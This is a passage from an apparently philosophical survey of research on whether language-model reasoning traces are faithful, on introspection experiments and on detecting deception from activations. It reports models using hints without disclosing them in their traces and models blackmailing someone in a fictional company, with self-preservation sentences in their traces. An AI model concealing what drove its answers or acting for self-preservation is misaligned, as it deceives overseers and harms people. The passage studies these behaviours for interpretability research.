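Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 per cent of the time on average across the six kinds of hint, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. For the message about unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1, so neither model consistently disclosed hints more often. Unfaithful traces were longer on average than faithful ones, so brevity is unlikely to explain the omissions. Training that rewarded only correct answers made disclosure more common at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

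Both models date from early 2025, and the exact rates may not hold for later ones. Still, the results show that the traces on these questions can't be treated as complete reports of what caused the answer. The traces may still have affected the answer. The hint might have changed it directly, or it might have led the model to write down more points in favour of Saturn, which then made it answer "Saturn". In the second case, the model would be reasoning in its trace, but with a bias that it didn't mention.

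It is also unclear whether the hint was the model's reason for its answer or only influenced it. An advertisement can lead someone to buy one brand of soap without being one of her reasons, and people often fail to notice such influences. The message about unauthorised access is harder to treat as only an influence, because a model that relies on it is relying on an explicit statement of the answer.

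### Changing the trace

Researchers can test whether the answer depends on the trace by changing the trace. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), on models that had not received the later training in reasoning. In one test, they inserted a mistake into a sentence of the trace and let the model continue. Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 24, and its trace is changed to give 17 times 4 as 78 instead of 68. If the model then answers 418 instead of 408, it has relied on the changed trace. The researchers also cut traces short, reworded them and replaced them with meaningless filler.

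The answers depended on the trace far more in some tasks than in others. In some, the models usually gave the same answer whatever was done to the trace, and larger models tended to rely on it less. Filler didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that traces help because of their content, not merely because they give the model more forward passes. Rewording the trace didn't remove the benefit, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a code hidden in the exact phrasing.

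If inserting a mistake into a trace doesn't change the answer, the model might have ignored the trace, or it might have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The model would also probably not have written the mistake itself. Paul Bogdan and colleagues avoided this second problem in *Thought Anchors* (2025) by having the model write its own alternatives. They stopped a trace just before a given sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the answers with those it reached when the sentence stayed in place.

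Deleting a sentence may have no effect simply because the model writes it again in other words. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations in which the new sentence, T, differed in meaning from the original, S. They defined the importance of S as the difference between two distributions of answers A, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance(S) = Σ p(A | T) · log[p(A | T) / p(A | S)].

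Suppose the model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent with the original sentence, but gives each answer half the time with a different sentence in its place. The original sentence's importance is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms. If the replacement doesn't change how often the model gives each answer, the importance is zero.

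In one problem, a small version of DeepSeek R1 had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal as a check, which made it much more likely to reach 19.

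Across the problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter more than sentences that carried out a calculation. The calculations may still have been necessary. Once the model has decided to convert the number to decimal, it will probably do the same arithmetic in every rerun, so the researchers' method attributes the effect to the decision. On problems like these, the trace clearly does more than explain an answer the model has already reached. The sentences that matter most also resemble the prompts that Frankish says people give themselves when they think slowly.

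### How much of an effect passes through the trace

The same method can help to explain the unmentioned hints. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 20 per cent of the time without a hint and 70 per cent with one. Researchers then take the traces it wrote with the hint, put them after a prompt without it, and find that the model gives the answer 60 per cent of the time. Let P(h, t) be the probability of the answer given a prompt h and a trace t, with 1 for the hinted version of each and 0 for the other. Then

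total effect = P(1, 1) − P(0, 0) = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50

effect through the trace = P(0, 1) − P(0, 0) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

In this example, four-fifths of the effect passes through the trace even though the model never mentions the hint there. Researchers call this kind of calculation mediation analysis.

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Uzay Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied traces in which the model followed a hint without mentioning it. The hint's influence built up gradually over many sentences and persisted when they removed the hint from the prompt. So the hint had affected which considerations the model wrote down, and the model used those considerations to reach its answer, even though the trace was a poor report of what had influenced it.

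The researchers also examined cases in which models blackmailed someone in a fictional company. The traces contained sentences about self-preservation, which look like an explanation of the blackmail, but resampling these sentences had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. This is worrying for anyone who wants to read a model's intentions from its trace, because a sentence that gives a plausible motive may not lead to the action. The result doesn't show that the model lacked the motive, which could have affected the action by another route.

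Other studies find that the role of the trace varies even within a single problem. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst 2026) discusses two. Martin Tutek and colleagues removed the information in particular reasoning steps from a model's weights, rather than editing the text, and found that some steps mattered to the prediction and others did not. Anish Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that a trace's influence was often confined to a few short stretches. According to Šekrst, traces mattered more on problems that required more computation and in models trained to reason, while larger models without such training often did not rely on what they had written.

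This pattern makes sense if models use traces when a problem requires them. Similarly, a person may write out the steps for 17 times 24 but not for 2 times 3, although she could do so for either if a teacher asked.

### Whether the model already has the sub-answer

Even if a model uses its trace, it may have worked out the result before writing it down. Keito Kudo and colleagues tested this in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* with short arithmetic problems. Suppose the model is given a = 1 + b and b = 4 + 1, and asked for a. It has to find the sub-answer, b = 5, and then the answer, a = 6. Kudo and colleagues trained probes to predict both values from the activations at each token and layer, and looked for the point at which a probe was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

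Before the model began writing its trace, the probes were right about the sub-answer 51 per cent of the time and about the answer 18 per cent of the time. While it was writing the trace, they were right 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models compute these results while writing and do not have them when they finish reading the problem.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) argues that probe results like these are hard to interpret, whether the score is high or low. A low score doesn't show that information is absent. Merin took arithmetic word problems and made ten copies of each that differed in a single digit. By comparing the copies, a classifier could usually recover the digit from the activations at the last token of the prompt. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reached at most 52 per cent accuracy, even after training on 45,000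 questions.

A high probe score is ambiguous too. Every word or digit that Merin varied, including the name of an irrelevant colour, affected the activations at the end of the prompt. If those activations contain the 4 and the 1 separately, a probe may predict 5 fairly well even if the model has not added them.

Merin then repeated Kudo and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the nine models they had used. The table gives the new results and the original ones as Merin reports them. Always guessing the most common value of the sub-answer would be right about 20 per cent of the time.

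| Measure | Kudo and colleagues | Merin |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the sub-answer, before the trace | 50.5% | 64% |
| Probe for the answer, before the trace | 17.9% | 32% |
| Probe for the sub-answer, just before answering without a trace | 69.1% | 74% |
| Problems the model answers correctly without a trace | 77.8% | 69% |

Judged by the probes alone, the case for an early sub-answer looks a little stronger in the new results. The activations also contained more than separate copies of the two digits. But if the model had computed b, the information in the activations should have corresponded to the sum in addition problems and the difference in subtraction problems, and Merin's test for this was inconclusive.

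Merin got clearer results by replacing activations while the model answered without a trace. In a second problem, a = 3 + b and b = 2 + 1. The answer is 6, as in the problem above, but b is 3 instead of 5. If the model works out b when it reads the equation and carries the value forward, then replacing the activations at the later tokens of the first problem with those from the second should change its answer from 6 to 4, because it would add the 1 from the first problem to the 3 from the second.

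This happened in at most 0.3 per cent of pairs, even though Merin replaced all the activations at the five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. Replacing the activations at one of the original digits produced the predicted answer in 88 to 90 per cent of pairs, so the model could give that answer. When the model answers directly, therefore, it doesn't carry b forward as a separate result. It seems to compute the answer late, since the original digits kept affecting the answer until layer 23 of 28.

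The model may still do some of the computation early. When Merin used pairs of problems with different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8 per cent of cases. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer. The model may begin to form the answer there, or it may store some of the digits there and combine them later.

When the model wrote a reasoning trace, Merin couldn't establish whether it had the sub-answer before it started writing. Once the model had written "b = 5", replacing the part of the activations that represented this value changed the final answer to match the replacement in 81 per cent of pairs. Merin points out that this was close to guaranteed, since the 5 was already in the text. But the result does show that the model read the sub-answer back, as someone doing long division reads the numeral she has just written.

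The same model behaves differently with facts it knows well. Merin asked it for the capital of the country a given city is in. The model worked out the country at the city's name, without writing it down, and replacing its representation of the country there changed the answer in 79 per cent of pairs. If the model had written "the city is in Japan" in a trace, it might have been reporting a step it had already taken. At the end of the prompt, a classifier could still identify the country at least 92 per cent of the time, but replacing the activations there had no effect in most layers. A researcher who used only a classifier could therefore have found the step in a place where the model wasn't using it.

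### Keeping to a belief as the text grows

If a trace is one continuous piece of reasoning, what the model believes at one point should bear on what it believes a few sentences later. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay the same as its context gets longer. In ordinary tests, a model that is good at the task looks consistent because it finds the right answer both times, so they wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. A simple example would be choosing a prime number from 3, 5, 7 and 11. A model that picks 7 has no reason to switch to 11 later, but its skill at finding primes won't keep it at 7 either.

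Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics made them more consistent in this sense, but it also led to more failures of logic. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency don't necessarily go together. A model's underlying preference can therefore shift during a trace that reads well, or stay the same during one that contains mistakes. Neither would be surprising in a person, but a shift without any reason in the text would make it harder to treat the whole trace as one person's train of thought.

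### Unfaithful traces and human self-narration

Šekrst sees the mismatch between a trace and the computation behind it as a way in which models resemble people. She draws on narrative theories of consciousness from Dennett and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, according to which conscious experience is partly a story we tell about ourselves without full access to what is going on in our brains. Her main evidence comes from patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere, the patient got up, and the left hemisphere, which controls speech, supplied a reason such as wanting a drink.

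Šekrst compares the left hemisphere to a model writing a trace. In both cases, one process produces the behaviour, and another produces a fluent explanation without access to it. She argues that AI developers face a conflict. They want faithful traces so they can check what a model is doing. But if a model could read its own activations and describe them accurately, the trace would be a measurement rather than a story, and it would lose the feature that made it a candidate for conscious narration. Šekrst doesn't claim that models are conscious or that narrative theories are true. She asks developers to document when they train models to write faithful traces, because this training alters what consciousness researchers might later want to study.

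One objection is that a trace could match the computation by luck. In the Dallas example, a model might write that Dallas is in Texas while its Texas features were active, even though it hadn't used those features to write the sentence. Šekrst accepts this but replies that developers couldn't rely on such a match, because it might disappear as soon as the model had an incentive to hide something. They would want the computation to produce the description.

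Her comparison works best when the explanation comes after the behaviour, as when Claude added 36 and 59 and then described a method it hadn't used. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, and the passes that produce the answer can use it. The patient's remark about wanting a drink didn't make him stand up, but the sentence about converting to decimal did help DeepSeek's model reach 19. Šekrst allows that a weak model may need the text it has just written, but she thinks a stronger model can often solve the problem first and write a plausible explanation afterwards. That may happen on easy questions, but it didn't happen on the problem about binary digits.

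The comparison still helps distinguish the two levels. When someone gives a false explanation of why she stood up, the explanation is hers, and it is false of her. We don't attribute her words to her visual system or speech muscles just because she is mistaken. So the fact that a trace is unfaithful is not evidence that it is subpersonal. It may show that the model is wrong about itself, if there is something for the trace to be wrong about.

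### Reasoning, report or output

On the harder tasks, the evidence suggests that the trace affects the answer. Models needed the trace to answer two-hop questions about newly learned facts, and on hard mathematical problems, a different plan led to different answers. The trace can't be merely a report in these cases, because the model doesn't reach the same answer without it. It could still describe the steps accurately as the model takes them, as people do when they calculate aloud.

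The hinted questions show that traces are not always complete reports of what caused the answer, since some leave out the hint. But *Thought Branches* suggests that much of the hint's effect can pass through what the model writes. We could compare this to a committee whose minutes omit a bribe. The members did discuss the arguments in the minutes, and those arguments may have persuaded some of them, but the bribe explains why nobody raised other arguments.

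The claim that the model reasons by writing is much less plausible for easy questions, where the answer often stays the same whatever researchers do to the trace. The experiments don't settle whether such a trace is a report or just more text. A report should depend on what it reports, so to find out, researchers would have to change how the model reaches its answer and check whether the trace changes too. For example, if the question asks for the capital of the country a city is in, they could replace the country in the model's activations and check whether the trace names the new country.

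Even when a model's answer depends mostly on the trace, the trace may not be reasoning by the whole system in Frankish's sense. A spreadsheet program may store a subtotal in one cell and read it back to compute a total. Changing the subtotal would change the total, but nobody would say that the program wrote the subtotal because it believed that this would help. The model's written "b = 5" could likewise be a working part of the mechanism that happens to be in English. Marks and colleagues are uncertain whether the network treats a trace as the Assistant's thinking or as a calculation, which is partly the same question.

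Editing the trace can't show whether the model writes it for a reason or whether it is only part of the subpersonal process that produces the answer, because both views predict that the answer will change. Researchers could instead change the model's reasons for writing the trace. They might give it a calculator and tell it, in some conversations, that the calculator often makes mistakes. Someone who writes out sums to get them right would do so mainly when she distrusted the calculator, and would go back to writing them out if she found it had made an error. If a model did the same across many tools and tasks, without having learned the habit from similar examples, its writing would look more like something it does for a reason.

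## Tests of what models can report about their own states

Access is one of Stich's two marks of belief, so a state that a model can report has at least one feature that the visual system's record of displacement lacks. But a report is evidence of access only if it depends on the state it describes. A language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people describe their thoughts and researchers describe how models work, so it can give a sensible answer about itself without access to the state in question. Claude apparently did this when it said that it had carried the 1.

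### Three kinds of access

In *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1978), Dennett distinguished three meanings of "access". One is computational access, which one part of a program has to another if it can use the other's results. In a chess program, the part that picks moves may receive only a single score from the part that evaluates them, without the details behind it. Parts of the human visual system have computational access to information about tiny eye movements, although the person does not have access to it.

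A programmer gains public access to a program's intermediate results by adding a routine that prints them. Dennett compared this routine to a press secretary. Henry Kissinger, as US secretary of state, acted on information that the president's press secretary, Ron Nessen, never received and so could not pass on. The information a system uses to control its behaviour may overlap a great deal with what it can print, but it doesn't have to.

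Personal access is the person's own access to what she is conscious of. It differs from the access that a print-out routine has, and from the access of the public that reads the routine's output. But Dennett thought the right arrangement of computational access could amount to personal access. He imagined a buffer memory that receives some of the results of perception and problem-solving, along with a partial record of the system's goals and beliefs. The system introspects when a control component queries this memory. The control component may censor the answer, interpret it or draw inferences from it before directing the output of a speech component.

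In an experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett, people heard a different recording in each ear and attended to only one. In that ear they heard "He put out the lantern to signal the attack," which could mean that he extinguished the lantern or placed it outside. Some of them heard "He extinguished the lantern" in the other ear. They couldn't report this sentence, but they tended to interpret the ambiguous one accordingly. Dennett concluded that their brains had worked out what the unattended sentence meant without sending the result to the memory.

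In a language model, later layers have computational access to what earlier layers add to the residual stream. A probe gives researchers a kind of public access, whether or not the model can report what the probe detects. Personal access in Dennett's sense would require the model to be able to question, interpret or withhold what it reports, not just be pushed towards a word by an activation.

### Wrong answers about one's own choices

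People are often wrong about why they chose something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with common-sense theories about what usually influences choices, so an observer can often produce the same explanation.

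A shopper who is wrong about why she prefers a pair of stockings can still correctly report that she prefers them. Dennett held that people have conscious access to the results of their mental processes but not to the processes. A model that doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer may likewise have access to the answer but not to its cause.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) reports a comparable test of models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B. In one example, a model chose between two drugs that were each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug was better on every attribute. The model then named one attribute as having mattered most to its choice.

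To infer what actually drove the choices, Freedman and Toni fitted an equation to each model's answers to 400 problems. Let p be the probability of choosing drug A, and d the difference between the drugs on an attribute f, counting low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1. Then

log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f.

The fit estimates how much weight, β, the model gives each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.4 for adherence, and β₀ is zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and adherence, one level worse on safety and equal on durability, the log odds of choosing A are 1.5 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.9. The model should then choose A about 71 per cent of the time, mainly because of efficacy. If it chooses A but names adherence as the main reason, its report doesn't match the fit.

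On new problems about drugs, public policy and software, the equation predicted the choice 80 per cent of the time, but the attribute the model named matched the one inferred to have driven the choice only 61 per cent of the time. Some mismatches occurred because two attributes mattered almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes differed most in influence, models named an attribute other than the inferred one 11 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent where the top two differed least.

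The equation could also misidentify the attribute that drove a choice, so Freedman and Toni removed attributes from the prompt in 314 cases where the equation's result didn't match the model's report. Removing the attribute identified by the equation changed the choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute named in the report. The equation was the better guide to what affected the choice, though the named attribute often mattered too.

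Freedman and Toni also showed each problem to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, without choosing a drug. The top-scoring attribute matched the inferred driver 61 per cent of the time, the same rate as when the model had just made the choice. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's point about observers. If the model had special access to the choice it had just made, its report should have been more accurate than a fresh assessment. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the model had the same weights in both conversations and might have reproduced the same preferences.

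Freedman and Toni conclude that models have "superficial beliefs", meaning that they choose as if certain attributes mattered more to them but have limited ability to say which ones. An interpretationist could attribute these priorities to the model despite its mistaken reports. In Stich's test, a researcher would instead ask the model whether efficacy matters more than safety, and the model might answer correctly even if it misreported what caused its choice.

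### Asking a model about an injected concept

Researchers can check a model's report about a state more easily if they put the state there themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread." He subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

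For Lindsey, an introspective report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and not rely on the model reading its own earlier words. The model must also represent the state as one it is in. Suppose researchers inject the concept "love" into a model's activations and ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because the injection made that word the most likely. Asking whether it notices an injected thought is a harder test, because making "love" more likely doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that passing this test is only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state.

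Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected concepts at the layer and strength that worked best. A trial counted as a success if the model answered coherently, reported detecting a thought before using the injected word, and named the right concept. When Lindsey injected nothing, neither this model nor the other publicly released Claude models gave any false alarms in 100 trials, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent.

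In some of the failures, the injected vector affected what the model wrote, but the model did not report it. After Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm. The unattended sentence affected Lackner and Garrett's listeners in a similar way.

The table shows how Lindsey tested other explanations for Opus 4.1's successes.

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
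|---|---|---|
| The model has learned to play along with such questions | Ask without injecting anything | No false alarms |
| The vector makes the model say yes to anything | Inject concepts during unrelated questions that it normally answers with no | No more yes answers than usual |
| The model notices the concept in its own words | Count only answers that report a detection before using the word | About 20% of trials still succeed |
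| The model claims a detection so that it can mention the concept | Invite it to discuss any concept it likes if it detects nothing | It still detects 18% of injections |
| Any disturbance has the same effect | Inject random vectors | Even much stronger ones produce reports in only 9 of 100 trials |

The prompt was the same on every trial, so what Claude learned from text about language models can't explain why it named constellations on one trial and algorithms on another. That learning could explain much of the rest of what Claude wrote, such as its remark that an injected concept seemed to stand out unnaturally. Lindsey could not check these descriptions and warns that the model may have made them up. A single answer can therefore contain both a report that depends on the injected state and a description learned from text.

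When the model claimed to detect a random vector, it named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern. Lindsey suggests that some mechanism might detect activations that are unusual for the context. Such a mechanism could detect that something was unusual without identifying the concept. After the model has reported detecting something, the injected vector could lead it to name the concept through the ordinary effect of steering. The model could therefore pass the test without access to the content as its own thought.

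The later study *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses almost the same question but scores detection and identification separately. It also tests whether models can identify the concept when they must name one. These scores should make it easier to tell whether the two abilities depend on the same state.

Training and prompting also affect these reports. Models trained only to predict text detected injected concepts no more often than they reported one when none had been injected. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the proportion of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of its 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

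In his most natural test, Lindsey didn't mention injection to the model. He asked it to say the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. If he had injected "bread" while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant to, and it made up a reason. Injecting an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the reply didn't have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on earlier activations, which remain available through the key-value cache, and not just on the text.

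Part of the network may compare a reply with an earlier prediction and affect whether the model apologises. This is a simpler explanation than describing the model as remembering what it had intended. The test worked best just over halfway through the layers, whereas detecting injected thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this difference as evidence of several narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability to introspect.

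### Activations that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked more generally whether some of a language model's activations play a role similar to that of the shared workspace in the global workspace theory of the human brain. On that theory, many specialised processes work separately, and information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters the workspace. What the researchers describe resembles Dennett's buffer memory.

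They began by measuring how a small change in the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. Averaging over tokens and 1,000 texts gives a matrix,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t.

The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, multiplies an activation by this matrix, rescales the result and applies the network's last step to give every word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Suppose a small change at one layer raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in one text and 0.2 in another, and lowers it by 0.3 in a third. The lens uses the average effect, which is only 0.1, so it gives little weight to a link that depends on the context.

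Each word has its own direction in the activations, and only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about 10 per cent of the activation's variance.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before it answered "Soccer". Swapping the soccer direction with the rugby direction changed the answer to "Rugby". They then made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part contained only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's five most likely on 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so on 5 per cent. This effect disappeared when the researchers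 stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers.

The researchers selected these directions for their effects on words, so it isn't surprising that they affect reports. Their role in reasoning is more informative. When the model was asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the text. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state, it answered "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping the unwritten step led Sonnet 4.5 to give the expected answer 70 per cent of the time.

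The researchers also swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed, whereas the earlier experiment with Texas and California tested only the capital. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. So some of these states contribute to several conclusions, as beliefs do in Stich's account, although the mixed success rate leaves the extent unclear.

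### A boundary within the forward pass

If the J-space marks a boundary between states that a model can report and states that it can't, information about the same topic can fall on both sides. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it processed a question about the passage. The model then reported that the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence they had inserted.

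"Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, but changing it affected only some of them. The model must also have had information about the language in some other form, which guided its writing much as stored grammar guides a speaker. Finding "Spanish" in the J-space is therefore not enough to conclude that the model is using that state to write Spanish.

In another example, the model continued a text broken into lines of similar length. It broke its own lines in about the right place, with no numbers in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared there and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to "65". The same swap didn't affect where the model broke lines when it was only continuing the text, but in that case there were no numbers in the lens to swap.

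Stich would ask whether the question about line length brought an existing belief to mind or led the model to form a new one. He thought that asking Hess's subjects about the woman's pupils would lead them to form a new belief. To find out which happens in the model, researchers could ask it for the line length, change the number in the J-space and have it continue the text in the same conversation. If the model reported 65 but still broke its lines after about 46 characters, the state it could report would differ from the one that guided its writing.

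Being able to report a concept also differs from believing something about it. In a version of Lindsey's test, Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. Without an injection, the most likely next word was "elephant", which had already appeared in the lens while the model read the user's message. When they injected "lightning" into that message, the model named lightning at the right point in its reply and not before. This supports Lindsey's finding that models can identify injected concepts. It doesn't test whether models notice an injection, because the researchers wrote the claim of detection, and it doesn't suggest that the model believed anything about elephants or lightning.

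The lens may also miss states that the model can report. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and swaps of number words often failed. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them there in a form the lens doesn't capture. Their results are stronger evidence for a distinction between two ways of using information than for a complete list of which information is used in each way.

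The comparison with the human workspace is limited too. In the brain theory, information circulates between specialised processors, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found their effects within a single forward pass, which has no such loops. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience, so their results don't supply the conscious judgements that Smithies requires. Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the brain theory, to contribute to an *External commentary* that it published. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that the report changed while they were writing, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement gave the work expert scrutiny but not an independent replication.

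### Moore's paradox

Stich distinguished agreeing with a statement from saying that one believes it. G. E. Moore noticed that the two are hard to separate in one's own case. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without my knowing, but it would be absurd for me to assert it, because by asserting that it is raining I present myself as believing it.

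Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise this absurdity by asking whether it made sense for someone called Robin to say, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." With one exception, the models found such sentences less sensible than coherent ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. They were much more willing to accept Robin's sentence if she was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding the second as her own comment. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 for an ordinary coherent sentence. The models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting that the gate was closed, as well as to the words.

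Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these judgements came from thinking about what a speaker would say. In one case, Robin has evidence that a glass walkway is safe but doesn't believe it is. Most models ruled out her saying that it is safe but that she doesn't believe it. But when told that she had said this and asked what situation she might be in, many of the same models accepted that she might have the evidence without believing the walkway is safe. Reasoning made this mismatch more common. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore in more than 89 per cent of their traces.

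Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. They treat the traces only as supporting evidence, since traces can be unfaithful. The questions were about Robin, so the results don't show whether the models' own assertions express beliefs, just as a philosophy student might recite a rule about Moore's paradox and still believe what she says about the weather.

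But the results do show why it isn't enough for a model to avoid contradicting itself about its beliefs. It could learn from text that "It is raining" goes with "I believe that it is raining," and follow this pattern without using any state that guides its other behaviour. People also tend to answer "Do you believe it is raining?" by thinking about the weather, not about themselves. Stich's test requires the answer about the rain and the answer about the belief to depend on the same state.

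Researchers could test this with a model trained to believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The experiments by Lindsey and by Gurnee and colleagues mostly involved single words, and Lindsey suggests extending his method to whole propositions. If researchers could find a state that leads the model to recommend 450°F, they could suppress it and then ask the model, in separate conversations, for a recipe, the correct temperature, and its own belief. They could also ask what the training documents said, since that answer should stay the same. If the model began recommending 350°F but still said that it believed in 450°F, its report would come from something other than the state that had guided its advice.

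## Reading internal states to detect deception

Asking a model whether it is lying is a poor test, because a lying model may also lie in its answer. Some researchers therefore hope to detect deception from the model's activations.

### What a lie requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it.

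A person can lie by saying something true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. Someone who repeats a false rumour she believes is not lying, and neither is an actor who doesn't expect the audience to believe his lines. People can also deceive without lying. If John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, she can suggest that she hasn't by replying truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, even though she went on a date with him last night.

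*Lying and Deception* notes that some philosophers deny that a liar must intend to deceive. Even without that condition, a liar says something she believes to be false.

Beliefs and intentions belong to the whole agent. When a prisoner lies, we attribute the lie to him and not to the part of his brain that produces speech. A detector reads a model's activations, so concluding from its output that the model is lying requires a further claim that links those activations to what the model believes and intends. The link could be indirect, as it is when interrogators catch liars by their tension. Lying sometimes gives people away by making them tense, but tension isn't itself a lie, and honest people can be tense too. To find out how reliable such a sign is, interrogators need cases where they know by other means who was lying.

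### A log of beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging", in which a program takes a full description of what an AI system is computing, perhaps with facts about its surroundings, and lists the system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. This is more ambitious than a lie detector. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. An ideal log would also show which attitudes were reasons for which others, and which mechanisms produced them.

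Such a log could distinguish a system that believes a war has begun from one that is trying to start a war, whereas a method that finds only concepts might find the concept of war in both. To show that a chatbot lied about a refund, a log would have to contain a judgement that the refund has not gone out, the goal of making the customer believe that it has, and a link from that goal to what the chatbot wrote. Without that link, the log would not rule out that the chatbot wrote it for some other reason.

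Chalmers takes the idea from David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how someone could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the facts about a human brain, but researchers can record nearly everything a network computes. They still lack a complete theory of how such facts determine attitudes. Most existing theories are based on what causes a state, what the state causes, or both.

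Chalmers reviews several methods that might contribute to a log. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that a model stops completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restore the original activations one place at a time to see which restorations bring back "Paris". After researchers edited a network at such a place, it generated statements that the tower was in Rome and advice to fly there to see it. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

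Probes usually have to be trained separately for each proposition. Feng and colleagues partly avoided this in a small artificial world by training one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name went with which country. They could then combine the outputs into whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

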